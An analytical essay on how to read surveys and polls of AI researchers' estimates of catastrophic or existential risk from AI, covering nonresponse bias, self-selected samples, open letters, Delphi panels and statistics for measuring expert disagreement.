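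AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such motives might explain about 10% of refusals, although it thinks this unlikely. If that were true in 2023, these people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have given less than a 10% chance, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 46.5% to about 42.5%. This correction is modest for a single round, but about as large as the rise between 2023 and 2024.

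### A larger survey with a lower response rate

AI Impacts defends its methods partly by comparison with a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025. That survey had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the 2023 ESPAI, but its response rate was 4%. AI Impacts also says that O'Donovan's team chose the survey population by a method that was not transparent, did not appear to report any effort to measure nonresponse bias, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts is judging a competitor here, and it later removed 23% of the replies to its own 2024 round, though for a stated reason. Even so, ESPAI has the advantage that readers can check much more easily who was eligible.

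The difference between response rates of 15% and 4% is less informative about bias. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to answer each survey, the two surveys would have the same bias. The lower response rate only raises the maximum possible bias.

The two surveys got different results because they asked different questions. Portfolio describes what appears to be the same study, a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. In ESPAI, 47% of those who received the general wording in 2023 gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. A researcher may give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation. For nonresponse alone to explain the gap, the ratio of worried researchers' response rate to other researchers' would have to be about 29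 times as large in ESPAI as in the other survey, which is implausible.

### Did the bias change between 2023 and 2024?

In his reply to lilly, Christiano said that nonresponse is less of a problem for tracking how the community's views change over time. He is right if the bias stays constant. Suppose worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to respond in both years. The observed shares giving at least a 10% chance, about 46.5% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, would then imply true shares of about 37% and 41%. The true rise would be 4.3 points, close to the observed 4.5.

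The median would be less reliable. True shares of 37% and 41% answering 10% or more are both below one half, so the median among all the invited researchers would have stayed below 10%. Even a constant bias can therefore make the published median double when the median in the field did not.

A change in the ratio of response rates between the two opinion groups could also account for the rise in the share. The odds rose from 0.87 (46.5 to 53.5) to 1.04 (51 to 49), so if opinion had not moved, the ratio would need to have grown 1.2-fold. If the starting share were 45% instead of 46.5%, the ratio would need to have grown 1.27-fold.

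Small changes in who responds could produce this rise. Suppose that worried researchers and others both answered at 15% in 2023, and that in 2024 the worried answered at 11% and the others at 9.1%. The overall response rate in 2024 would be 10%, matching the actual rate, and the share giving at least a 10% chance would rise to 51% without anyone changing their mind. Changes in response could also have hidden part of a real shift in opinion. If worried researchers were 1.2 times as likely as others to answer in 2023 and equally likely in 2024, the true share rose from 42% to 51%, twice the published increase.

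AI Impacts wrote its defence about the 2023 round, and much of it does not apply to the rise in the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Its worst-case calculation for people who drop out supports the 2023 median, because the 45th percentile of the answers is still 5%. The 2024 median fails the same test, because only about 51% of answers were at 10% or above, which puts the 45th percentile below 10%.

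Researchers invited in 2024 could also tell more easily than before what the survey covered. Headlines about the 2023 results had appeared that January, followed by press criticism that the survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts usually links to earlier surveys in its emails. It says those linked in 2023 did not give prominence to extinction, but the abstract of the 2023 paper does mention it. If reluctance like Dietterich's caused no refusals in 2023 and a tenth of them in 2024, that alone would explain the rise. Researchers who refused for this reason would then make up 9% of all those invited in 2024, and 51% × 0.91 is 46.4%, almost exactly the 2023 share.

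Answers to other questions offer a partial check, because an influx of worried respondents should have changed them too. The share who favoured slower progress hardly changed, so there was no large influx of people who want a slowdown. But Portfolio reports that the share of all respondents who favoured "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. Either some people who already wanted slower progress came to feel more strongly, or more people with strong views answered.

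A small change in who responded does not seem enough to explain the 2.1-point rise in the mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. Suppose that in 2023 people who gave less than 10% averaged 2%. The others must then have averaged about 32% to produce the overall mean of 16.2%. Moving 4.5% of the sample from the lower group to the higher would raise the mean by only about 1.4 points. To explain the full rise, selection would have to favour people with very high estimates especially, or some respondents must have raised their estimates.

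Respondents who had thought little about the subject would provide a better test. If the share of them giving at least a 10% chance rose as much between 2023 and 2024 as it did among everyone else, an influx of strongly concerned respondents could not explain the rise. AI Impacts could publish that comparison from data it already has, along with the proportion of respondents each year who had thought "a great deal" about the subject. The comparison would be imperfect because some people would have left the low-interest group between surveys, as in the earlier example of researchers who became safety specialists.

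### A swing that was mostly in the sample

Political pollsters have been able to study this problem more closely. During the 2012 American presidential campaign, most polls showed large swings, especially after the first debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, when Romney appeared to gain several points. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel, Rivers and colleagues, 2016) found that most of the movement came from changes in who answered. When the news was bad for a candidate, his supporters became less willing to take part in polls.

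Gelman and colleagues combined ordinary polls with two panels, a very large one of Xbox users and another with a high response rate. Campaign events changed who answered each day more than they changed how people intended to vote. Adjusting for age, sex, race and education, as most pollsters do, was not enough to remove the resulting false swing. It largely disappeared when they also adjusted for respondents' party, ideology and vote at the previous election.

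This is a reason not to rely on AI Impacts' demographic comparison to rule out nonresponse bias in the trend. In 2012, pollsters could have matched the population perfectly on age, sex and education and still reported a swing that hardly existed, because enthusiasm had shifted between people who were alike in those respects. Among AI researchers, the nearest equivalent to party is interest in AI risk, which may develop within months, whereas party attachment lasts for years.

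A past vote is more useful because later events cannot change it. The nearest equivalent for researchers would be a public act that an analyst can look up for everyone invited to a survey, including those who don't reply. Tens of thousands of people signed open letters about AI risk in 2023. If AI Impacts compared its list of invited authors with the signatures, it could calculate how much more often signatories responded than other invitees in each round, and whether that ratio had changed. The comparison would identify only people who had gone public, but analysts would have to guess less about nonresponse.

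The 2012 election polls are only a partial parallel to the surveys of AI researchers. Voters had mostly made up their minds before the debate, and the campaign gave them little new information about policies. AI researchers had better reasons to revise their views between 2022 and 2024, because the technology was changing quickly. The polls show that selection can create a convincing trend, but they don't establish that it created the trend in researchers' views.

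### Surveying after alarming news

Events that might change researchers' minds can also change their willingness to answer, so a survey taken just afterwards reflects both effects. Grace and colleagues note that ChatGPT, two widely signed letters about AI safety, and the first government moves to regulate AI all came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

The share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% in a year when news coverage might have drawn in more worried respondents. If nobody had changed their mind, the response rate of the less worried, relative to that of the worried, would have had to rise by about half to produce this fall. News may also motivate sceptics to respond, particularly when they think the press is exaggerating.

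Nonresponse bias will be a harder problem for the next round of ESPAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the argument that followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew in many people outside the field. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement clearly shows greater concern, whatever happens to response rates. But an invitation to a survey about the future of AI progress can no longer seem neutral to anyone who followed that argument. Worried researchers may be more likely to respond because they see the survey as a chance to be heard, and sceptics may be less likely to respond because they expect it to produce another headline.

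Unlike the December 2024 answers, a poll by the technology news site Cybernews is subject to this influence. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026). In ESPAI's 2023 round, 41% of respondents answered 10% or more to the hundred-year wording of the extinction question.

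The similar figures can't show that opinion stayed the same over those three years, because Cybernews asked a different question of a much smaller group. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes the respondents as people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including papers without peer review. Without a list of the people invited, nobody can calculate the response rate or compare respondents with nonrespondents.

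## Polls whose respondents chose themselves

The Cybernews poll is one of several on AI risk with no published list of the people invited. When no such list exists and respondents choose to take part, they form an opt-in sample.

Suppose 60 people follow a link to a poll and 45 of them say they are worried about AI. That result could come from a field in which half of all researchers are worried and the worried are three times as likely to follow the link, or equally from one in which a fifth are worried and the worried are twelve times as likely to follow it.

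A poll whose respondents chose themselves can show what those people think and how they differ. If the same people answer twice, it can also show whether they changed their minds. It can't show how common a view is in the field, and two such polls can't show a trend in the field's opinion, because each may attract different people. Polls whose organisers pick the respondents have a similar limit, since the results depend on whom they pick.

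### A lecture audience

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 180 people came, and 129 of them answered an anonymous poll before the talk. This 72% response rate is far higher than any ESPAI has achieved, but the audience had already selected itself by choosing to attend an evening lecture with that title.

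Soares and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who moderated the event, report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which focuses on the 89 people who answered both before and after. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% in ESPAI's 2023 round. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject.

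Kestin and Soares list self-selection among the reasons for the gap, along with the different population and the two years between the surveys. They also changed the question, telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and replacing ESPAI's blank box with seven bands. Four of those bands began at 40% or higher, which may have made high answers seem normal. Because all these things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the gap each one caused.

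The poll is much better evidence about the effect of the talk. The same 89 people answered both times, so changes in who responded cannot explain the shift. Twenty-nine gave a higher band afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down, but these numbers are too small to show a pattern.

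Listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, and this could have exaggerated the shift. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the results from the other 89 would overstate how persuasive the talk was.

### The summit of February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Its organisers polled attendees before the 2026 meeting and published the answers of the 59 who consented. The median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as ESPAI's 2023 median.

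These 59 people were the ones who were invited by the organisers, chose to come, answered the poll and agreed to publication. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with certain ideas, given them influential memos to read, polled them and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. One of the pollsters replied that a meeting about existential risk was bound to select for concern, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. This reply addresses the complaint about the memos, but the guest list has more influence on the 25%.

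Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 26% of respondents in ESPAI's 2024 round gave a probability of at least 25% across the three wordings. At the summit, at least half did. If both groups had come from the same pool and understood their questions in the same way, people with such high estimates would have had to be about three times as likely as others to appear in the summit's results. A meeting on this subject could easily produce a difference of that size.

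The poll is more useful for showing disagreement among the attendees. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. Attendees who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). With a sample of 59 people, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and zero.

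Attendees also leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Outsiders would expect this group to favour work on misaligned AI, and a result that runs against a sample's expected bias is usually more credible. But the critic pointed out that widely read memos had promoted work on preventing human power grabs. The question also left it unclear whether more money for one cause meant less for another.

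### Whether 2021 can be compared with 2026

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had made an early attempt to survey much the same community. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, most of them at six organisations that included OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. Forty-four replied, a response rate of 38%. He could calculate this rate because he knew roughly how many people had received the survey, so it was not strictly opt-in.

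Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20%. A second question asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%. Other researchers had surveyed a wider set of organisations in 2020. The table compares the three surveys and uses the question about intentions for Bensinger's.

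| | 2020 survey | Bensinger, May 2021 | Summit, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approached | Staff of twelve organisations and some independent researchers | About 117 people, mostly at six organisations | Attendees of the meeting |
| Published answers | 75 | 44 | 59 |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
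| Cause | AI, including its misuse | AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | Any |
| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% | 34% |

The direction of the trend depends on which earlier result is compared with the summit's median of 25%. That median is higher than the 10% in the 2020 survey and the 20% for Bensinger's question about safety research, but lower than the 30% for his question about intentions.

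The 2020 and 2021 surveys were less than a year apart, and the 2020 survey covered more ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, yet its median was a third as high. The answer format may explain part of the difference. Respondents in 2020 chose from a list of 33 probabilities, of which 14 were below 10% and only two were above 90%, while Bensinger's 2021 survey let people enter any number.

The mix of employers also affected the result. On the question about intentions, MIRI staff gave a mean of 80%, and people from the other named organisations gave about 28%. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, so the mean for the 27 was about 37%. In the 2020 survey, one of 43 worked there, and with that proportion the mean of Bensinger's 27 would have been about 29%. The larger share of MIRI staff therefore raised the mean by about eight points, roughly four times the rise in ESPAI's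 mean between 2023 and 2024.

For a fair comparison with Bensinger's 2021 survey, the summit's organisers would have had to ask his question, with the same outcome, the same cause and no deadline. They would also have had to reach the same kinds of people in the same way and record where respondents worked, so that an analyst could adjust for the mix of employers. The summit question counted every cause, which would raise its figure. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from dangers such as nuclear war. But the question counted only outcomes before 2100, which would lower the figure. Bensinger's survey can no longer be repeated exactly because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the six organisations it covered, closed in 2024.

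His survey was still a useful test of his own impressions. He had predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five of these organisations would put the chance of such a loss through unsolved safety problems above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who were safety researchers at those five, 11 (58%) did. Either he had overestimated how worried this small community was, despite working in it, or it had become less worried since he first made the prediction in 2017.

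### Polls by news organisations

The published accounts of the Cybernews poll don't make clear whether it was opt-in. Playtech reports that Cybernews ran it online with 103 respondents, 44% of them from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy says whether Cybernews wrote to authors it had chosen or circulated an open link. The poll was limited to authors of AI papers, but an eligibility rule is not a sampling frame. Cybernews could have checked that all 103 respondents were eligible without knowing how many other eligible people saw the questionnaire and ignored it.

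Sandle nevertheless reads the poll as a sign that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". Showing such a change would require an earlier measurement of the same population. ESPAI is the closest available, and about 68% of its respondents in 2022 already wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. That kind of unease was therefore widespread among researchers well before October 2026.

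Sandle also reports that more than half want to slow or stop frontier development. That figure, 55%, combines the 39.2% who wanted it slowed with the 15.7% who wanted a temporary halt. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so the true share could be below half. Playtech put only the 39.2% in its headline, so readers of the two articles could form different impressions of the same poll.

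Comparing the respondents' own worries is more informative. Of the 103, 39 chose misuse of AI by people as the greatest risk of the next ten years, 29 chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 21 chose misaligned AI. Their estimates of an AI catastrophe don't measure how hard they think alignment is, because many may think alignment is manageable and still expect people to do great harm with AI.

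The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet appears to have chosen its respondents. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the newspaper's questionnaire to 50 Nordic researchers and experts. They considered the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put it at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it.

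That last group would be a problem for anyone averaging the answers. If the three professors averaged 70% and the other 47 people averaged 10%, the mean would be 13.6%. If 20 of the 47 then declined to give a number, the mean of the remaining 30 answers would be 16%, although nobody's opinion had changed. Leaving out people who think the question is unanswerable would give more weight to those with firm views. Omni avoids this by reporting that the researchers are divided, and 50 hand-picked answers can't support a stronger claim.

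### Experts chosen for their expertise

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, openly and deliberately selected the respondents for its Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. According to the group's press release, carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continued.

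The 10% figure is hardly comparable with ESPAI's 2024 median. The Delphi experts looked five years ahead, and their definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. An outcome could therefore qualify through financial losses alone without coming near extinction. Selecting specialists in AI risk also favours people who think the subject is worth a career. The panel's answers can show what specialists think, but not what AI researchers in general think.

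The panel's comparison of two scenarios doesn't depend in the same way on whom MIT FutureTech picked, because the same experts judged both. With cost-effective precautions in place, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. As a group, then, the experts saw serious danger and expected these precautions to reduce it.

Delphi participants influence one another by design. MIT FutureTech's experts gave their ratings anonymously, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but people may still move towards the group. If five experts start at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% and each moves halfway to the median, they end at 6, 7.5, 10, 15 and 30%. The median is still 10%, but the mean has fallen from 17.4% to 13.7% and the range has halved.

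Revising answers after the first round may well improve the forecast, since people can correct mistakes and learn facts they had missed. But the final answers are then no longer 272 separate opinions. If MIT FutureTech repeated the study, it should compare the first-round answers from each study, because later answers would partly reflect which arguments happened to circulate that year.

### Open letters

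An open letter resembles a poll with one possible answer. People who agree can sign it, but readers cannot tell whether those who didn't sign disagreed, never saw the letter, were too busy or feared their employer's reaction. Newspapers still quote the number of signatures as a measure of opinion.

"Pacing the Frontier" is a public statement that employees of the leading AI companies signed in the summer of 2026. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The count later reached 1,386, a rise of 22%.

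The rise in signatures doesn't mean that a larger share of employees agree, because the number of employees changes too. If 10,000 people could have signed in July and 13,000 by the later count, the share who had signed would have fallen from 11.3% to 10.7%, even though 252 more people had signed. Also, the total can only go up unless the organisers remove people who leave or change their minds. Jacob Coxon, for example, is on the July list but resigned from Anthropic in September.

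It isn't clear which employees to count when calculating the share who signed. The signatories include recruiters, sales staff and a content producer as well as researchers, which suggests that anyone at the companies could sign. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so its 191 signatories are fewer than one in 500. If, hypothetically, only 5,000 of its employees worked on AI and all the signatories were among them, the share would be nearly 4%.

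Comparing signature counts between companies is also unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement himself, and people take less of a risk in signing when their chief executive has done the same. Anthropic's 533 signatures might reflect that lower risk, or they might mean that its staff are more concerned than Google's.

The list shows that at least 533 people at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI were willing to support the statement, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. No survey has reached so many people at these companies, whose staff are often missing from the conference lists that ESPAI uses. The 267 anonymous entries, nearly a quarter of the total, suggest that many employees would say things in a confidential survey that they would not say under their own names. If the organisers published the date of each signature, analysts could see whether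 people signed in bursts after particular events, but not whether those events had changed people's minds or prompted people who already agreed with the statement to sign it.

The best example of what a denominator adds is a sentence that has been used as both a letter and a poll question. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of three polls that have since used the same sentence. Agreement was 70% among 1,001 American voters in July 2023, about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% among the 89 people at Soares's lecture in March 2026, before he spoke.

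Unlike a count of signatures, each of these figures is a share of a known number of people. In order of date, though, they would show support for the statement falling sharply within about a year and then more than doubling. The wording was the same each time, but the groups were very different. Even the two polls at Harvard reached almost entirely different kinds of people, since only four of the 89 at the lecture were undergraduates.

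## Measuring how far experts disagree

Repeated surveys can track disagreement as well as averages. Ten researchers who all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% have the same mean as ten who divide evenly between 0% and 20%, but a government might reasonably treat the two groups differently, since at least half of the second group must be substantially wrong. Dispersion is how far respondents' answers lie from one another. Claims that experts are converging or splitting into camps are claims about dispersion, but people often support them with figures that measure something else.

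### What people mistake for disagreement

The most common mistake is to read a narrower confidence interval around a group's average as a sign of growing agreement. The interval shows how precisely a sample estimates the average, and its width shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. In their chart of HLMI forecasts, Grace and colleagues draw a band around the combined curve for each round. The 2023 band is thinner than the 2022 one, and they explain in the caption that the reason is the larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging". The HLMI question had 461 usable answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, so the 2023 band would have been about half as wide even if researchers had disagreed exactly as much in both years.

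Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He reports that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual respondents' curves would cover almost the entire chart, and he draws the middle half of the curves instead.

A wide forecast can also come from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose that everyone in one field thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive in 2035 or 2075. In another field, half the members are certain of 2035 and half are certain of 2075. Averaging the members' forecasts gives the same curve for both fields, even though the first agrees completely and the second is evenly divided. ESPAI's combined forecast from 2023 gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That curve alone doesn't show how much of its width comes from each respondent's uncertainty and how much comes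 from disagreement between respondents.

Adamczewski reports experts' uncertainty separately from their disagreement. Pooling the questions about tasks and occupations, he finds that the median forecast gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which describes the uncertainty. He describes the disagreement with the range covering the middle half of the experts, which was 1% to 60% for 2048 and 25% to 100% for 2103.

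Finally, some of the spread is error in answering. A researcher may write 5% on Monday and 10% on Thursday without having learned anything in between. Statisticians measure spread with the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and the standard deviation, which is its square root. If errors have nothing to do with opinions, the variances add up:

measured variance = variance of real opinions + variance of errors

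If experts' real opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the errors in their answers have a standard deviation of 8 and are unrelated to those opinions, the measured standard deviation is 17, because 15² + 8² = 17². If a clearer questionnaire halved the errors, the measured figure would fall to 15.5, and experts would seem to agree more even though their opinions had not changed.

Some ESPAI respondents gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace's team removed 92 such answers out of 5,218 in 2022 (1.8%) and 555 out of 17,793 in 2023 (3.1%). Plausible-looking errors stay in the data, but their effect can be estimated because each respondent was asked two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. Suppose the answers to each question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the correlation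 between the two sets of answers was 0.7. The shared variance would be 0.7 × 400 = 280, equivalent to a standard deviation of 16.7 points. That would be a cautious estimate of real disagreement, since differences in the questions' wording could also lower the correlation.

Differences in wording add to the spread whenever an analyst pools several versions of a question. When the 2023 survey asked for the probability of full automation within 20 years, the mean answer was 34.7% in the group asked about tasks and 12.3% in the group asked about occupations. Pooling equal numbers from each group would give a standard deviation of 11 percentage points even if everyone within a group gave the same answer. The survey assigned the wordings at random, so this part of the spread isn't disagreement between people. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or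 unstable" for this reason, but he pools the versions because he thinks readers need a single result.

### Choosing a statistic

The same answers can look widely spread on one measure of dispersion and closely grouped on another. The table below shows four invented groups of nine researchers, each giving a probability of catastrophe in per cent. The middle half runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, and its width is the interquartile range. The last column gives the share of each group's variance that lies between its lower and higher answers when the group is split at the point that best separates them.

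| Group | Answers (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Middle half | Standard deviation of log-odds | Number at 2% or less, and at 30% or more | Variance between the two best sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 12.8 | 5–20% | 1.30 | 2 and 2 | 81% |
| One person becomes alarmed | 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 90 | 26.5 | 5–20% | 1.87 | 2 and 2 | 89% |
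| Two people become dismissive | 0.01, 0.1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 13.1 | 5–20% | 2.76 | 2 and 2 | 81% |
| Two camps | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 25, 30, 30, 30 | 13.6 | 2–30% | 1.64 | 5 and 3 | 99% |

One person who moves from 40% to 90% doubles the standard deviation, while the middle half doesn't change at all. Extreme answers distort the standard deviation even more in forecasts of dates, which have no upper limit. Grace's team recorded the answer "never" as 100,000,000 years in 2023. Among the 875 people who supplied years for HLMI, the median time until a 90% chance was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years, which four answers of "never" are enough to produce. For dates, an analyst has little choice but to use the middle half or a similar range.

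Log-odds are another way to measure the distance between two probabilities. An event's log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.60, 5% has −2.94, 46% has −0.16 and 50% has 0. The gaps between 1% and 5% and between 46% and 50% are both four percentage points, but in log-odds they are 1.65 and 0.16, so the first is about ten times as wide.

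Percentage points suit decisions about how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because if the catastrophe would cost a fixed amount, a rise of four points adds the same amount to the expected loss wherever it starts. Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence it would take to move one person to another's estimate. Moving from 1% to 5% takes evidence that is about five times as likely to turn up if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, while moving from 46% to 50% takes evidence that is only 1.2 times as likely.

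In the third group, two people who were already doubtful become almost certain that nothing will go wrong. The standard deviation barely changes when measured in percentage points, but doubles when measured in log-odds. On a question where half the answers are 5% or less, the percentage scale hides most of the disagreement among sceptics.

A serious drawback of log-odds is that 0% has log-odds of minus infinity. In the 2022 round, AI Impacts found that 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI a probability of 0%. An analyst would have to replace those zeros with some small number, and the result would depend heavily on which number they chose. Suppose a quarter of a sample answers 0% and everyone else answers 10%. The standard deviation of the log-odds is 1.0 if each zero is counted as 1%, and 3.0 if it is counted as 0.01%. Adamczewski had the same problem when averaging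 forecasts on the odds scale, and he rejected the method for headline results because the replacement value is so subjective. Analysts could report the share of zeros separately and calculate the log-odds spread for the rest.

Counting the people in each tail avoids both difficulties and is easy to explain. But the count doesn't measure how far out the tails go, so the first three groups look identical in that column.

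None of these statistics reliably detects two camps. The standard deviation of the fourth group is almost the same as that of the first, although nobody in the fourth group answered between 2% and 25%. The last column separates these two groups (99% against 81%). But perfectly evenly spread answers would score 75%, and the second group scores 89% because of one extreme person, so an analyst must also check that both sets are reasonably large. A more formal method, the dip test, measures how far the answers lie from the closest distribution with a single peak. With thousands of respondents, the heaps of answers at 5% and 10% could register as separate camps, so the analyst should look at a histogram too.

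In the 2023 answers on timing, Adamczewski found a big cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100% for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100. He calls opinion on this question "extremely polarised". He found no strong split on HLMI for any year. The split over occupations may come partly from asking the question in two forms. Half of the people asked for the probability of full automation within 50 years gave 10% or less. Others were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Half of them gave at most 70 years for a 50% chance, and half gave at most 100 years for a 90% chance. If the histograms pool both forms, as his combined curves do, people who saw different forms would tend to land in different clusters.

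### How a change of respondents alters the spread

Dispersion has composition effects just as averages do. An analyst who has sorted respondents into groups can write the overall variance as a sum of two parts. Let s be a group's share of respondents, v its variance and m its mean, and let M be the overall mean. Then:

overall variance = sum over groups of s × v + sum over groups of s × (m − M)²

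The first sum is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance between the groups' means. In the invented field where safety specialists average 30% and everyone else averages 8%, suppose the standard deviation is 20 points among specialists and 10 among the others. When specialists make up 10% of respondents, the variance within groups is 0.10 × 400 + 0.90 × 100 = 130. With only two groups, the variance between them is the product of their shares and the squared gap between their means, here 0.10 × 0.90 × 22² = 43.6. The total variance is 173.6, so the standard deviation across all respondents is 13.2 points.

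| Specialists' share of respondents | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Overall standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 106 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| 10% | 130 | 43.6 | 13.2 |
| 25% | 175 | 90.8 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 250 | 121 | 19.3 |

If specialists grow from 10% to 25% of respondents and nobody changes their mind, the standard deviation still rises from 13.2 to 16.3 points. About half of the increase in variance arises because specialists disagree more among themselves than other respondents do, and the other half because the two groups are closer in size.

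The variance between the two groups is largest when they are the same size. If specialists grew to 75% of the field, it would fall back to 90.8. A field moving from one consensus to another therefore looks most divided halfway through, whether its members change their minds or new people join. A rise in dispersion does not necessarily mean that the conflict will last.

The reverse case is easier to misread. Suppose specialists start at 25% of respondents, but most of them then take jobs at frontier companies and stop publishing, so the survey no longer invites them and their share falls to 2%. The specialists' views don't change, while the other researchers become more divided, and their standard deviation rises from 10 to 12 points. The overall standard deviation still falls, from 16.3 to 12.6 points, and the mean falls from 13.5% to 8.4%. A newspaper would probably report, wrongly, that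 AI researchers had become calmer and closer to agreement.

An analyst can correct for this by recalculating the second round with the groups weighted as they were in the first. In this example, that gives a standard deviation of 17.3 points, so disagreement in the original mix of people went up. The correction depends on the few specialists who remain. If they made up 2% of a sample the size of ESPAI's in 2024, there would be about 32 of them, and the estimate of their spread would be very uncertain. As with averages, if people can join a group after changing their minds, weighting by that group would remove some real change.

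The background traits that AI Impacts records account for very little of the disagreement about risk. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Across the measures of seniority that Grace and colleagues checked, the share ranged from 48.0% among people with at least twenty years in their field to 62.3% among those with at least 100 citations. Even if half the sample had come from a group at 48.0% and half from a group at 62.3%, the difference between the groups would account for only about 2% of the variance in whether people gave 5% or more. Changes in respondents' seniority could therefore hardly affect the spread on this question. Changes in how many respondents already cared about AI risk could affect it more, because people who have thought more about the subject answer differently.

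Selective answering can also distort the spread of answers without changing the average. Suppose an organisation invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 would answer 2%, 500 would answer 15% and 250 would answer 28%. The true mean is 15% and the true standard deviation is 9.2 points. People at both ends care more about the subject, so 20% of them reply, compared with 10% of those in the middle. The organisation receives 50 answers of each kind. Their mean is still 15%, but their standard deviation is 10.6 points.

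The error formula for means has a counterpart for this situation. When the respondents' mean is correct:

bias of the respondents' variance = covariance of answering and squared distance from the mean ÷ response rate

In the example, the squared distance is 169 at both ends and 0 in the middle, the covariance is 4.2 and the average response rate is 15%, so the variance is too high by 28 (112.7 instead of 84.5). Suppose that a year later everyone responds at the same rate of 10%. The mean answer stays at 15%, but the standard deviation drops from 10.6 to 9.2. Experts would appear to have converged slightly, but only because people with strong views had become as reluctant to reply as everyone else.

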